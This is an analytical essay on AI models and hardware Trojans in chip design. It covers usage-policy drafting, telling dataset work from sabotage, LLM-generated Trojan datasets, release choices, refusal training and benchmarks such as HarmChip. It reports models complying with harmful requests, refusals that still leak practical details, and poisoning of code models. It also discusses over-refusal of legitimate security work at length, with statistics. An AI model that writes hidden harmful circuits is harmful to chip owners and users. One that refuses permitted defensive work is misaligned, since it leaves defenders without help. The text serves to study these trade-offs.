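The chapter also leaves out many of the models that people use to write Verilog. Signing the code is voluntary, and the safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the EU's AI Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common way to estimate that number is to multiply six by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens (the fragments of text a model learns from). For Llama-3-8B, with 8 billion parameters and about 15 trillion tokens, this gives roughly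 7 × 10²³, less than a tenth of the threshold.

### A sample rule

Since neither the policies nor the laws settle whose permission counts for a chip design, a provider or chip company will need its own clause. It could be as short as this:

> You may not use the model to create a hardware Trojan, add one to a design or disguise one, unless the work is for research, teaching or testing and you have the right to alter the design or written permission from someone who does. A hardware Trojan is a hidden function that would harm the people who own or rely on the chip. The altered design must not go into a product, or to anyone outside the project who does not know it contains a Trojan. You must keep a clean copy of the design, a list of your changes and any written permission, and we may ask to see them. You need no permission to explain how Trojans work, to look for them or to remove them. If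 we have good reason to think you have broken this rule, we may suspend your access while we investigate. We will give you our reasons, and you may appeal. If a Trojan may have reached people who do not know about it, we may warn them.

The definition requires both concealment and harm because designers also hide harmless things, such as a watermark that proves who wrote a block. An undocumented debug port is a harder case because it helps engineers but may also give an attacker a way in, and the simplest answer is to document it.

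Suppose a chip company pays a security firm to plant ten Trojans and see whether the verification team finds them. The company has agreed in writing and the altered copies never go to the foundry, so the audit is legitimate. The verification team can't know about the Trojans in advance, which is why the second clause refers to people *outside* the project. If the design includes a block licensed from another vendor, the chip company may have no right to alter it, and the firm should then leave it alone or get the vendor's permission.

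A student who adds a Trojan to an open-source processor for a course is also within the rule, because the open-source licence gives everyone the right to alter the code. Posting the result online without a warning would break the rule, and so would submitting the change to the original project as an improvement. Because the provider sees only a user who claims to be a student, it also needs identity checks, and criteria that separate defensive dataset work from preparation for an attack, to check the claim.

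In the third case, a contractor adds a circuit to a client's design without the client's knowledge. The contractor has no permission, and the design is going into a product, so this is a plain breach. It is still a breach if the contractor considers the circuit a fair precaution, such as a cut-off that disables the chip unless the client pays. The contractor could write the cut-off into the contract so that it is no longer hidden.

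Now suppose the contractor owns the block and sells it to the client with the Trojan inside. A rule based on the owner's consent would allow this, because the contractor had the right to alter the code. The sample rule forbids it because the contractor has given the Trojan to a client who doesn't know about it.

### Whether rules bind anyone but the willing

A usage policy will not deter a determined saboteur who is ready to risk prison, and it is even less of a deterrent to anyone who uses an open-weight model.

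Written rules are usually defended as a standard for refusals, bans and prosecutions, and they do provide one for refusals and bans. People who train a model to decline requests need to label examples as acceptable or not, and without a written rule two of them may label the same audit request differently. A provider will also find it easier to suspend a paying chip company if the company agreed to a clause that describes what its engineer did.

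A provider's usage rules offer only limited support for prosecution, because breaking them isn't in itself a crime. Under the US Justice Department's 2022 charging policy, prosecutors should not bring charges of unauthorized computer access merely because someone broke a website's terms of service. A clear rule can still help to prove intent, since an engineer who accepted it will struggle to claim they thought a hidden payload was normal practice.

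Rules also influence people who don't intend sabotage but might still do something harmful, such as a student who hasn't thought about where the code will end up, or an engineer whose manager wants an undocumented cut-off. But a badly drafted rule burdens only the people willing to obey it. A ban on training detectors with a model's output, for example, will stop a careful researcher but not an attacker. Before adopting a clause, a provider should therefore ask which honest users it would stop, and whether they could get permission quickly.

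## Telling defensive dataset work from attack preparation

A rule against hardware Trojans most hinders the people who build detectors for them. Researchers train machine-learning detectors on clean and altered designs, and they need designs with known Trojans to test even the detectors that follow fixed rules. They can't collect these from real attacks because nobody has reported one, as Krieg (2023) points out in *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB*. Researchers make their own Trojans instead, and some now ask a language model to write them, so a provider has to tell their requests from an attacker's.

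### Too few test designs, and most of them flawed

The standard collection is Trust-Hub, a public library of 106 altered designs. Its makers, Shakya, He and colleagues, explained in *Benchmarking of Hardware Trojans and Maliciously Affected Circuits* (2017) that the field lacked standard test circuits, and that a shared set would let researchers compare their detectors.

The library's 106 designs are very few for training a detector, and they aren't varied. In Krieg's inventory, 28 are versions of an encryption core and 25 are versions of a serial port, so half of the library covers just two kinds of circuit. Adding to it by hand is slow because, as Thangellamudi and colleagues note, somebody has to analyse each design, find a plausible weakness and write a change that leaves everything else working.

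Krieg also checked whether the Trojans were any good. An effective one had to do what its own specification said (correctness, C), compromise security in a way that an attacker could activate (maliciousness, M), stay hidden during design and verification (stealthiness, S) and survive synthesis (persistence, P). Effectiveness, E, requires all four:

E = C ∧ M ∧ S ∧ P

The symbol ∧ means "and", so one failure disqualifies a design. Krieg examined 83 designs, and three passed. The journal version of *Unleashing GHOST* cites this result as three out of 86, but the number in Krieg's paper is 83.

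The designs failed in many ways. Some triggers could never fire. Synthesis removed some payloads because nothing used their outputs. In one encryption core, the trigger activated only on its intended condition in simulation but was permanently on after synthesis. The altered version of that core also had five extra files, which anyone comparing its folder with the clean one would notice. Several of the serial ports couldn't send data even in their clean versions.

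Krieg's standard is strict. It assumes that the altered block has to pass as a drop-in replacement for the original, so a Trojan that needs an extra input or output pin fails. But a rogue integrator decides how the blocks connect and could connect the extra pin, so some of the 80 failures may be realistic enough for some purposes. A Trojan that disappears during synthesis, however, is no use as a model of something in a chip.

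A detector that has learned from such examples may recognise clumsy Trojans and little else. HW2VEC had an F1 score of 0.926 out of 1 on Trust-Hub's Trojans but caught none of GHOST's. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of Trojans found.) GHOST offered its own 14 Trojans as a remedy for the shortage, but at least seven would also fail Krieg's standard, because four need an extra input pin and three trigger by themselves in normal use.

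### TrojanInS

The largest attempt to fix the shortage is TrojanInS, a dataset that Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *TrojanLoC*. They started with the roughly 4,000 single-module designs in VeriGen, a collection of working Verilog designs from public code and teaching materials. For each design, they gave GPT-4.1 the clean code and a description of the Trojan they wanted, and had it produce four altered versions: one that changes the design's function, one that leaks information, one that denies service and one that degrades performance. Each altered design was supposed to work normally otherwise.

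The team then compared each altered file with its original to find the lines that GPT-4.1 had added or changed. Each dataset entry contains the clean file, the altered file, a label for every line and a note on the Trojan's type and purpose. Detectors trained on these line labels can learn to flag suspicious lines as well as classify whole files.

Xiao and colleagues put the number of altered designs at more than 16,000 in one place and more than 17,000 in others. Both can be true. Four altered versions of each of the "roughly 4,000" clean designs would make about 16,000. But the training and test sets together hold 22,065 modules, about a fifth of them clean, so there are probably about 4,400 clean designs and 17,650 altered ones.

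The 22,065 modules in TrojanInS are short, with an average of about 112 lines each and a total of about 2.46 million. The processor that the Georgia Tech team attacked is about 250 times as long as the average module, and TrojanInS has no designs of that size for a detector to train on.

It is also unclear how many of the Trojans would meet Krieg's standard. Xiao and colleagues call the designs validated, but they don't describe triggering each Trojan to see whether it worked. When they prepared the designs for a rival detector, the synthesis tool failed on 21% of them, which they attribute to missing submodules. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model with no special training on the dataset, correctly sorted 94% of the designs into clean and altered, so many of the Trojans may be easy to spot. TrojanInS has more than 150 times as many altered designs as Trust-Hub, but its size wouldn't make up for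 broken or obvious Trojans.

A smaller dataset from 2024 involved the same compromise. It contains 290 Trojans that ChatGPT-4 wrote for 29 modules, ten for each. The modules come from a processor, a Bitcoin miner and a hardware wallet, a device that stores cryptocurrency keys. The dataset's makers knew of no earlier Trojans for miners or wallets, so even crude examples were new. The Trojans are all fairly simple and use only two kinds of trigger. An expert could write better ones, but would need a very long time to write 290.

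### Why the wording settles so little

Each request in the TrojanInS project contained a working design, a description of the Trojan to add, and an instruction to leave normal behaviour unchanged. A rogue employee who wanted to sabotage a block would need to send the same things, so the two requests could match word for word, as could the answers. *HarmChip* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general point that defensive and malicious work on hardware use identical terms.

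A good test Trojan has to work, stay hidden and survive synthesis, and an attacker wants the same from a real one. If a provider tried to avoid this problem by helping only with Trojans that are weak, conspicuous or broken, the resulting datasets would repeat Trust-Hub's faults.

The user's stated purpose doesn't help much, since anyone can claim to be a researcher. Facts about the project are better evidence, especially if they are hard to fake. A reviewer can judge how strongly a fact suggests an attack by dividing the share of attackers for whom it is true by the share of defenders for whom it is true. For example, if 90% of attackers and 60% of defenders ask for inconspicuous signal names, the ratio is 1.5, and the request hardly matters. If 50% of attackers but only 1% of defenders want the change to go straight into a production design, the ratio is 50, and a reviewer should take the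 request very seriously. These percentages are invented. Nobody has measured the real ones for hardware Trojans, so reviewers will have to estimate them.

### Six signs, and how each can mislead

Reviewers can start by asking who owns the design, though the answer may mislead them. Xiao and colleagues and the GHOST team both used public code. A request to alter a textbook circuit is less worrying than a request to alter a company's confidential block. But companies also build products from open-source blocks, and an attacker can rehearse on a public processor before moving the Trojan to a private one. And a company testing its own verification team has good reason to send confidential code. The provider also may not know whose code it has received, because anyone can delete a copyright notice.

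A dataset needs clean copies and labels, because a detector's answers can't be scored without them. An attacker also keeps a clean copy, to check that the chip still works, and loses nothing by asking the model to label its changes, since labels make the result easier to check. It is therefore more useful to ask who else will have the clean copy. A rogue integrator has one, but its customers don't. An honest auditor also hides the clean copy from the verification team during a test, but someone at the client company should know where it is.

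A third sign is whether the target is a product already on sale or on its way to the foundry. Xiao and colleagues synthesised their designs with a library made for teaching, because using a foundry's own library might have broken a confidentiality agreement. If a project contains real foundry files or a tape-out date, the design is more likely to end up in a chip that someone buys. But auditors inside chip companies also have such files, and an attacker who works only on RTL code never needs to show them to the model.

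Returning repeatedly to the same design also seems suspicious, since an attacker usually has one target and a dataset needs many designs. But the GHOST study had Llama 3 attempt 40 Trojans in a single memory controller to find out which parts of its method made a difference.

A request to make a Trojan's code inconspicuous is weak evidence of motive. Before training their detector, Xiao and colleagues ran a script that deleted comments about Trojans and replaced telltale names, so that the detector couldn't score well by searching for keywords. The GHOST team also changed names, but to show how an attacker could get a Trojan past a reviewer.

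Asking for a Trojan that a *named* detector will miss is more serious, particularly if a particular chip company relies on that detector. But some projects, such as *TrojanGYM*, tune Trojans against detectors to improve the detectors. The provider can ask what the user will do with the Trojans that the detector catches and the ones it misses. A defender should have a plan for retraining the detector or reporting the gaps to its maker. An attacker can invent such a plan, but would find it harder to fake having carried it out if the provider checks later.

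Supervision is useful evidence if the supervisor, such as a professor, a contest organiser or a company's head of security, can answer questions independently of the user. The GHOST team took guidance from its university's research compliance office about who should receive its Trojans. Ethics boards are a less likely source of approval, because many review only research on people or animals. The GHOST team marked board review as "not applicable" for that reason, so missing board approval shouldn't count against a researcher. Supervisors can also be fictitious or complicit. For example, a manager at a dishonest integrator would confirm that the work was authorised. Access controls should be used to check that a person works where they say they do.

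The destination of the altered code is probably the best sign of whether the work is defensive, but it is also the hardest to observe. A Trojan harms nobody in a labelled archive on a university server, but it is an attack if it is in the folder from which a company builds its next chip. If an agent is working directly in the company's files, the provider may be able to see which folder it changes. In an ordinary chat, the provider can't see where the user puts the code. The destination can also change, since an archived file can later be put into a product.

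### Three invented requests

Suppose a student, an engineer and a consultant each ask a model to add a hidden harmful function to a design and leave the rest working. The function and the wording are the same in all three cases. The provider then asks some questions and gets these answers:

| | Student | Engineer | Consultant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose design? | Fifty open-source blocks | The employer's confidential block | An open-source block that several companies use in products |
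| Clean copies and labels? | Both, for every design | A clean copy, but no labels | Both, "for the client" |
| Is a product the target? | No | Yes, with tape-out in four days | The consultant won't say |
| Concealment? | No telltale names | The Trojan must pass the employer's checking tool | The Trojan must survive a careful review |
| Who supervises? | A professor, who confirms the project | Nobody, because it is "a surprise test" | A client, whose name is confidential |
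| Where will the code go? | A server in the laboratory | The production folder | To the client |

The provider should help the student. The designs are public, a professor has confirmed the project, and the labels will make the Trojans useful for training. The student might be lying about the server, but would gain little from 50 altered textbook circuits that nobody will manufacture.

The model should refuse the engineer's request, even though the explanation could be true, since companies do run surprise tests. A test doesn't require the altered file to be in the production folder four days before tape-out, and whoever ordered the test could confirm it without warning the verification team. If they do, the provider can help with a separate copy kept outside the production folder.

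The consultant's request could be for a test or for sabotage, and there is no way to tell which. Security firms test verification teams, and their contracts often keep the client's name secret. But an integrator who wanted to sabotage a product could also hire a consultant, who would send the same request and might believe it was for a test. Contacting the client wouldn't help, because it would only confirm that the client wants a Trojan, which is true in either case.

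The provider still has to answer. Let *p* be the probability that the request is part of an attack, *H* the harm that the model's help would then add, and *B* the benefit of helping if the request is genuine. On average, helping does more good than harm if

(1 − *p*)*B* > *pH*, or equivalently *p* < *B*/(*B* + *H*).

If the harm *H* would be 99 times as large as the benefit *B*, the provider should help only when *p* is below 1%. *H* should include only the harm that this model adds, so it is small if the consultant could get an equally good Trojan from an open-weight model. But *B* is then small too, because an honest consultant could also use the open-weight model, so the threshold may barely change.

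*p* is probably below any sensible threshold for the student and above it for the engineer. For the consultant, a reasonable person could put *p* at 0.5% or at 20%, and the formula doesn't show which estimate is right. The provider can offer something less dangerous instead, such as help with planning the test, or Trojans in a practice design that no company sells. This would make an honest consultant's test less realistic, but it would keep a dishonest one from getting the Trojan they wanted. If the consultant needs the original block, the provider should decline until the client has agreed in writing to keep the altered copy out of any product and has named someone outside the project who will hold the clean copy. A dishonest client could sign that too, but would leave evidence by doing so.

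### GHOST's release decisions

Even an honest project can help attackers through what it publishes. The GHOST team changed its mind about what to publish. The December 2024 preprint of *Unleashing GHOST* left out many implementation details, citing brevity rather than caution, and linked to all 14 altered designs on a public website.

A year later, the journal version reversed both decisions. It included the prompt templates, and the team said it was making its prompts and scripts open. But the team now shared the altered designs only with verified researchers from universities and industry, who had to write in and state their affiliation and intended use. It cited its compliance office's guidance on distributing offensive security material.

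It would arguably have been safer to release the altered designs and withhold the prompts and scripts. Each of the 14 Trojans belongs to one small open-source design and would need rewriting before it could go into anything else, whereas the prompts and scripts can be used on other designs and with newer models. Detector builders also need the altered designs more than they need the prompts. The team's restriction therefore hindered defenders while leaving the more reusable material open. It also came late, because anyone could already have downloaded the designs from the preprint's link.

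Publishing the prompts lets other researchers repeat the experiment and make larger datasets, and a skilled attacker could have written similar instructions without help. Krieg, however, warns that researchers who publish possible attacks "become part of the problem" by showing attackers what to do.

### Full release, gated release, or only the detector

The case for releasing everything is that outsiders can find mistakes. Krieg could show that 80 of Trust-Hub's designs were flawed only because the files were public. Even then, nobody documented the flaws for more than a decade, and researchers kept testing detectors on the flawed designs in the meantime. If the collection had been private, the flaws might never have been documented.

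*Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which four teams with 23 chip designers tried to protect finished layouts while three experts tried to insert Trojans into them. Even the best-protected layouts kept some exploitable weaknesses. The organisers chose full release, publishing the layouts, the Trojans, and the methods of both attack and defence. They argued that defences urgently needed more work and that others could now continue it. The risk is limited because an attacker would need access to the layout during manufacture, when these Trojans are inserted, and running the published system requires expensive commercial software.

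A less obvious danger of releasing an RTL dataset in full is that its Trojans could end up in the training data of Verilog-writing models. People who train these models gather public code, and the experiments with Llama-3-8B showed that a small share of flawed examples can plant a flaw in a model. TrojanInS keeps its labels separate from the code and, for training, removes the comments that mention Trojans. If such a file became separated from its labels, someone who collected it later would find no warning in it. A dataset's makers can reduce this risk by distributing the files in a password-protected archive, with the password in the instructions, and by putting a warning at the top of every file for users to remove before training.

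Gated release, which the GHOST team adopted for its designs, keeps out casual misuse and leaves a record of who asked for what. It also lets the team releasing the data attach conditions, such as a ban on passing it on. But a rogue employee of a chip company would pass an affiliation check, and a well-intentioned independent researcher might fail it. Gated release also depends on somebody answering the requests, in GHOST's case the paper's corresponding author, who may change jobs or lose interest.

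Researchers can also release the detector alone and keep the Trojans private. This gives chip companies a usable tool without giving anyone a malicious circuit, but others can't tell what the detector has learned. The GHOST paper could suggest why HW2VEC had missed its Trojans only because the designs in the detector's training data were known. A company with an unusual design would also want to retrain the detector, which it couldn't do without examples.

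A downloadable detector can also help attackers, since they can test a Trojan against it in private and revise the Trojan until it passes. In that respect, publishing the detector may be riskier than publishing a few hundred Trojans in old designs. Its makers can instead run it as an online service, limit the number of tests and watch for users who repeatedly submit one design with small changes.

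Knechtel and colleagues offer a related service to people who don't have the commercial software. A user uploads a protected layout and receives scores and copies of the layout containing Trojans, but has no access to the system that inserts them. This gives defenders test data for their own designs, which a fixed dataset can't do. The organisers must keep the service running, and users must trust them with their layouts, so a company with a confidential design may prefer to do the work itself.

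How openly to release a dataset depends mostly on how easily someone could reuse it in a real attack. Xiao and colleagues present TrojanInS as a contribution to the field, but their paper gives no download link. Full release would suit it well, because its Trojans are in short public designs and outsiders could check how many of them work. Gated access makes more sense for Trojans in a commercially sold processor and for scripts that can insert a Trojan into any design. Whatever they release, dataset makers should hold back a few hundred designs as a test set, because a detector or language model may have trained on the public data, and a high score could then reflect only memorized answers.

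## Training a model to refuse and testing the result

Most requests to a language model never reach a human reviewer, so the model has to decide by itself whether to answer them. Developers train it to decline harmful requests, but it may still help an attacker, or it may refuse someone with legitimate work, which researchers call over-refusal. Reducing one error often increases the other, so a provider needs to measure both.

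### From example answers to a written policy

A language model first learns only to continue text, and at that point it may continue a request for a Trojan as readily as a request for a clock divider. Developers then train it to act as an assistant, which includes training it to refuse harmful requests.

The simplest method is to train the model on example answers. Developers collect requests and write a good answer to each, which for a harmful request is a refusal. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make each answer more probable in response to its request. The model also learns to refuse new requests that resemble the harmful examples, though developers can't be sure in advance which similarities it will learn to recognize.

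Preference training uses comparisons. A person, or another model, looks at two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. They adjust the scores until this formula predicts the choices as well as possible:

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*₂ − *r*₁))

If a refusal scores 2 and a working Trojan scores 0, the formula gives an 88% chance that a person would prefer the refusal. The language model then writes many answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of answers more frequent. A variant called direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

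Developers can also train on a written policy. A model checks answers against the policy and either rewrites the ones that break it or gives them low scores. The rewritten answers serve as examples, and the scores replace many of the human choices. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for instance, describes training towards the values in a document called Claude's constitution. A policy can spell out distinctions that are hard to convey by example, such as whose permission counts for a chip design. When the policy changes, a model can relabel the training data much faster than people could.

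With any of these methods, the model learns whatever pattern predicts the right answer in its training data. If every training request that contains the word "Trojan" comes with a refusal, the word predicts refusal just as well as a harmful purpose does, and it is much easier to learn. To keep the model from relying on the word, developers need training examples of requests that name Trojans and deserve a full answer, and of harmful requests that don't name them.

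### A filter outside the model

Many providers add a filter, a separate program that checks whether the request, the answer or both belong to a forbidden category. If they do, the filter blocks the exchange or passes the request to a weaker model. It can stop an answer that the main model would have given. The provider can also retrain the filter without changing the model, or relax it for a single customer. However, a model trained to refuse can explain its refusal or help with part of the task, which a filter can't do.

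Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 illustrate the difference because they have identical parameters. Fable 5.1 is open to the public, with filters that block some work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser filters and is only for users Anthropic has vetted. When the filter flags a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. In Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, the filter triggered so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like the older model.

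The Next Web reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol for vetted users, was "trained to refuse fewer" of the riskier requests that could be used for either attack or defence.

Filters can sort requests by the type of work instead of the vocabulary. Fable 5.1's filter lets anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code but blocks the same search in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source. For hardware, a provider could similarly let anyone search RTL code for Trojans but block requests to insert one. This rule would also block people who build Trojan datasets, so they would need an exemption.

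### Why the word "Trojan" is a poor guide

If half of attackers' requests and half of defenders' requests contained the word "Trojan", a filter that blocked every request containing it would do no better than a coin toss. The real result would probably be worse, because people who teach a course on Trojans or want to detect one have good reason to use the word, while a saboteur doesn't and can ask for the same circuit without it.

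The words "payload" and "trigger" are also poor signs of malicious intent. In a network chip, the payload is the data that a packet carries, and engineers routinely call any signal that starts a measurement a trigger. A model that treated both words as warnings would obstruct ordinary design work without making sabotage much harder.

A model should therefore judge a request by the facts of the project, such as where the altered design will go, and ask for any that are missing from the conversation.

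### Declining only the harmful part

A model can give partial help instead of either answering fully or refusing. In the system card for GPT-5, OpenAI argued that training focused on refusals is brittle when the user's intention is unclear, and that a strict choice between answering and refusing is especially unsuitable for requests with both good and bad uses. OpenAI instead used "safe-completions", which trains the model to give the most helpful answer that stays within safe limits. This training depends more on what the answer contains than on what the user requested.

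For example, if a consultant asks for a Trojan in a client's encryption core, the model could decline to write it but review the existing code or write tests for parts of the core that the current tests don't cover.

Some models already offer safe, useful help when they refuse a harmful request. Wang and colleagues, whose HarmChip benchmark tests models on hardware security, compare three models' answers to one such request. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, wrote the attack code. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, declined and suggested defensive measures. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a theoretical analysis and some countermeasures, but no code. The comparison covers only one request, so it can't establish a trend.

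Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 gives an example from another field. A user asked for a voter registration message with a line implying that it might already be too late to register. The model wrote the message but changed that line, explaining that the wording would discourage the people the user wanted to reach.

Partial help can also go too far. In tests on other harmful subjects, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 sometimes refused the explicit request and then gave closely related practical details. In one case, it repeatedly declined to produce a list of invented political supporters but explained how to put one together. A model that refuses to write a Trojan but explains exactly where to put it and how to keep it hidden has given a competent engineer most of what they need. Testers therefore have to read partial answers, because the text after an opening apology can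 still be harmful.

This approach also does not help someone who builds Trojan datasets, because the model declines to produce the part they need. They can get it only if the provider is satisfied that the project is legitimate.

### What HarmChip measured

HarmChip, published in April 2026, is the main test of how often models help with harmful requests about hardware. It covers 16 domains, including hardware backdoors, attacks on memory and the theft of keys through power measurements. Wang and colleagues chose 120 threats from these domains and wrote three requests about each for an "Easy" set and three more for a "Hard" set, making 360 requests per set. They tested 16 models from 12 companies and calculated a compliance rate for each, which the paper calls the attack success rate:

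compliance rate = (number of compliant answers ÷ number of requests) × 100%

An answer counted as compliant if it gave substantive help, such as working RTL code or design advice someone could act on. Every other answer counted as a refusal.

| Model | Hard set | Easy set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.50% (45 of 360) | 44.17% (159 of 360) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.22% (170 of 360) | 71.11% (256 of 360) |
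| Devstral-2512 | 100% (360 of 360) | At or near 100% |

On the Hard set, the four best models each complied with fewer than 10% of requests, while Devstral-2512, a coding model from the French company Mistral, complied with all of them. GPT-4.1 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick complied with all or nearly all requests on both sets. A provider can therefore greatly reduce compliance through its choice of model, before adding any other safeguard.

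The results also depend on which requests are tested. Sonnet 4.6 complied more than three times as often on the Easy set as on the Hard set. With 360 requests, chance would typically move these rates by only three to five percentage points, so it can't explain the 32-point gap. A provider that reported only the Hard result would make the model look much safer. Neither result shows how often the model would help with real requests, which might resemble one set, the other or neither.

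### How far to trust the scores

In HarmChip, Wang and colleagues conclude that models both comply with harmful requests and over-refuse legitimate ones, a combination they call an alignment paradox. Their data support only the first claim. Models may well over-refuse in hardware security, but both of the paper's sets consist of harmful requests, and it gives no over-refusal rate.

Gemini 3 Flash judged every answer, including its own, so the compliance rates may be biased in favor of its answers or those of Gemini 3.1 Pro, another Google model that finished near the top. The paper reports no comparison with human judges that could rule this out.

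The team chose the two sets of 360 requests by sending 960 candidates to six of the 16 models, so the answers of these six influenced the test later used to score them. The description of the selection is hard to reconcile with the scores. The Hard set was supposed to contain requests that even the three most resistant of the six had answered, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the six, complied with fewer than 10% of those requests. Perhaps its answers varied a lot between attempts, or perhaps the description is wrong.

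Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't run the answers through EDA tools, so a compliant answer may contain a Trojan that doesn't work. Eight of Llama 3's GHOST attempts compiled, and HarmChip might have counted all of them as compliant, although only one produced a Trojan that survived synthesis. HarmChip can also underestimate the risk, because an experienced engineer might get a useful idea from an answer that the judge called a refusal.

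A model can also score well without being useful. Step-3.5-Flash had one of the two lowest compliance rates, and in the one example the paper prints, it returned an empty reply. The formula scores an empty reply the same as a reasoned refusal that offers defensive help, so a model that returned nothing to anyone would get a perfect score of 0%.

A May 2026 review by Knechtel and colleagues, all three of whom also co-wrote HarmChip, got the result backwards. It said that safety-hardened models showed "near-zero resistance" to disguised attacks, but HarmChip found near-zero compliance among the models it called safety-hardened. The review's wording is probably a slip, but anyone who relied on it would think refusal training had failed in the models where it worked best. The review also repeats the claim about over-refusal without giving a rate.

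### What happens to legitimate requests

The best figures on over-refusal come from software and network security, so they are only indirect evidence for chip design. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. Every request was legitimate because the students had the organisers' permission. The responses came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all released in 2024.

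The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The models refused requests containing one of 11 security keywords, such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", 2.72 times as often as requests without one (30.5% against 11.2%). They refused 34.3% of requests about analysing malware and 43.8% of those about making a system harder to attack, but none about reading logs.

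The keywords explain only a small share of the refusals. The published percentages imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained a keyword and that the models refused about 36 of these, so nearly nine in ten refusals were of requests without one. Campbell and colleagues also trained programs to predict which requests the models had refused, and measured how often each program ranked a refused request above an answered one. Guessing would score 0.5. A program given only keywords and claims of permission scored 0.572, while one given a numerical summary of the request's overall meaning scored 0.827. The models were probably reacting to a general resemblance to harmful requests. If a provider had a list of forbidden words, deleting "Trojan" from it would therefore not fix over-refusal.

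The requests being compared also differ by more than a single word. Those that mention exploits may ask for riskier tasks on average, so some of the difference in results could be due to the task rather than the wording.

The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had permission, compared with 11.6% of other requests. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate such claims with attacks because attackers make them too. They also highlight a 50% refusal rate for requests that contained both a keyword and a claim of permission, but the percentages imply that there were only about ten of these. With five refusals out of ten, the true rate could be anywhere from 19% to 81%. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) proposes that the system should supply proof of permission, instead of the user typing a claim. For a chip company,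 that would mean that the provider confirms an engineer's role and passes it to the model.

All of the refusal rates are probably too high. A program identified refusals by searching for certain phrases, including "could be used for", which can easily appear in a helpful answer. When the researchers checked 200 answers by hand, they counted 35% as refusals, while the program had counted 50%. Answers about exploits are especially likely to include a warning, so the measured difference between requests with and without keywords may also be too large.

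Over-refusal does harm even at lower rates. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) argues that restrictive models hinder security teams responding to an attack. According to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, some teams switch to open-weight models on their own computers after repeated refusals. The original provider can then no longer see that work, so excessive caution can weaken monitoring as well as annoy customers.

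### Results for newer models

Anthropic has tested newer models for both errors, again in software security. It gives the model the tools of its coding agent, Claude Code, and sends 61 harmful and 61 legitimate requests, ten times each. The harmful ones include writing malware, and the legitimate ones include testing a website for weaknesses. The June 2026 results, recalculated as error rates, were:

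| Model | Harmful requests not refused | Legitimate requests without successful help |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3.8% | 10.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.8% | 5.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7.6% | 8.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9.8% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.4% | 2.7% |

Of the five models, Mythos Preview does best on harmful requests and worst on legitimate ones, failing to help with about one in nine. It leads Opus 4.8 on harmful requests by only one percentage point, which is less than a single request counts for in a set of 61. On legitimate requests, Opus 4.8's error rate is less than half that of Mythos Preview. Sonnet 5 does worse than Opus 4.8 on both kinds of request.

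Anthropic changes the test over time, so comparisons between reports are unreliable. The same model, Sonnet 5, failed to help with 8.5% of legitimate requests in the June report and 3.1% in the September report. In September, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the harmful requests and helped with 98.4% of the legitimate ones.

These tests leave out the filters that surround some of the models. SC Media reported Anthropic's statement that Fable 5's filters blocked 100% of offensive cyber tasks in tests where nobody tried to evade them. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from June 2026, reports that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions set by the testing company Vals AI. A filter that blocks almost everything in a field will block the harmful requests too. Anthropic later adjusted the filter, and Fable 5.1 blocks fewer legitimate tasks than Fable 5 did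 at launch, though still more than Claude Opus 5.

A general over-refusal test can miss this problem. Fable 5.1 had an over-refusal rate of 0% on legitimate requests from 16 policy areas when tested without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a provider adds to every conversation). But Anthropic also ran that test without the production filters. Chip engineers use the model with those filters, so a provider should test the whole system as well as the model alone.

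OpenAI has also accepted more inconvenience for legitimate users. It says the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those on earlier models, and it lets blocked users retry on a less capable model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company warned that the safeguards on its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might also flag legitimate work. OpenAI trained Astra to apply stricter refusals to users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

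None of these newer results concerns hardware Trojans. A model that handles malware requests well might still miss a malicious change in RTL code or refuse to help someone look for one.

### Testing for both errors

Suppose a chip company is choosing between two invented models, X and Y. It sends each of them 200 harmful and 200 legitimate requests about hardware, with these results:

| | Model X | Model Y |
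|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 4 of 200 (2%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Legitimate requests refused | 90 of 200 (45%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |

A test with only the harmful requests would favour X, because it answered six fewer of them. If the two models were equally safe, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. X also refused 82 more of the legitimate requests, a difference far too large to be chance. Engineers who got no help with almost half of their legitimate work would soon look for another model.

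Whether Y is really better depends on how common harmful requests are and how much each error costs. Let *p* be the share of requests that are harmful, *H* the average harm from answering one, and *B* the benefit lost by refusing a legitimate one. If *c* is the compliance rate and *o* the over-refusal rate, the average loss per request is

*L* = *pcH* + (1 − *p*)*oB*.

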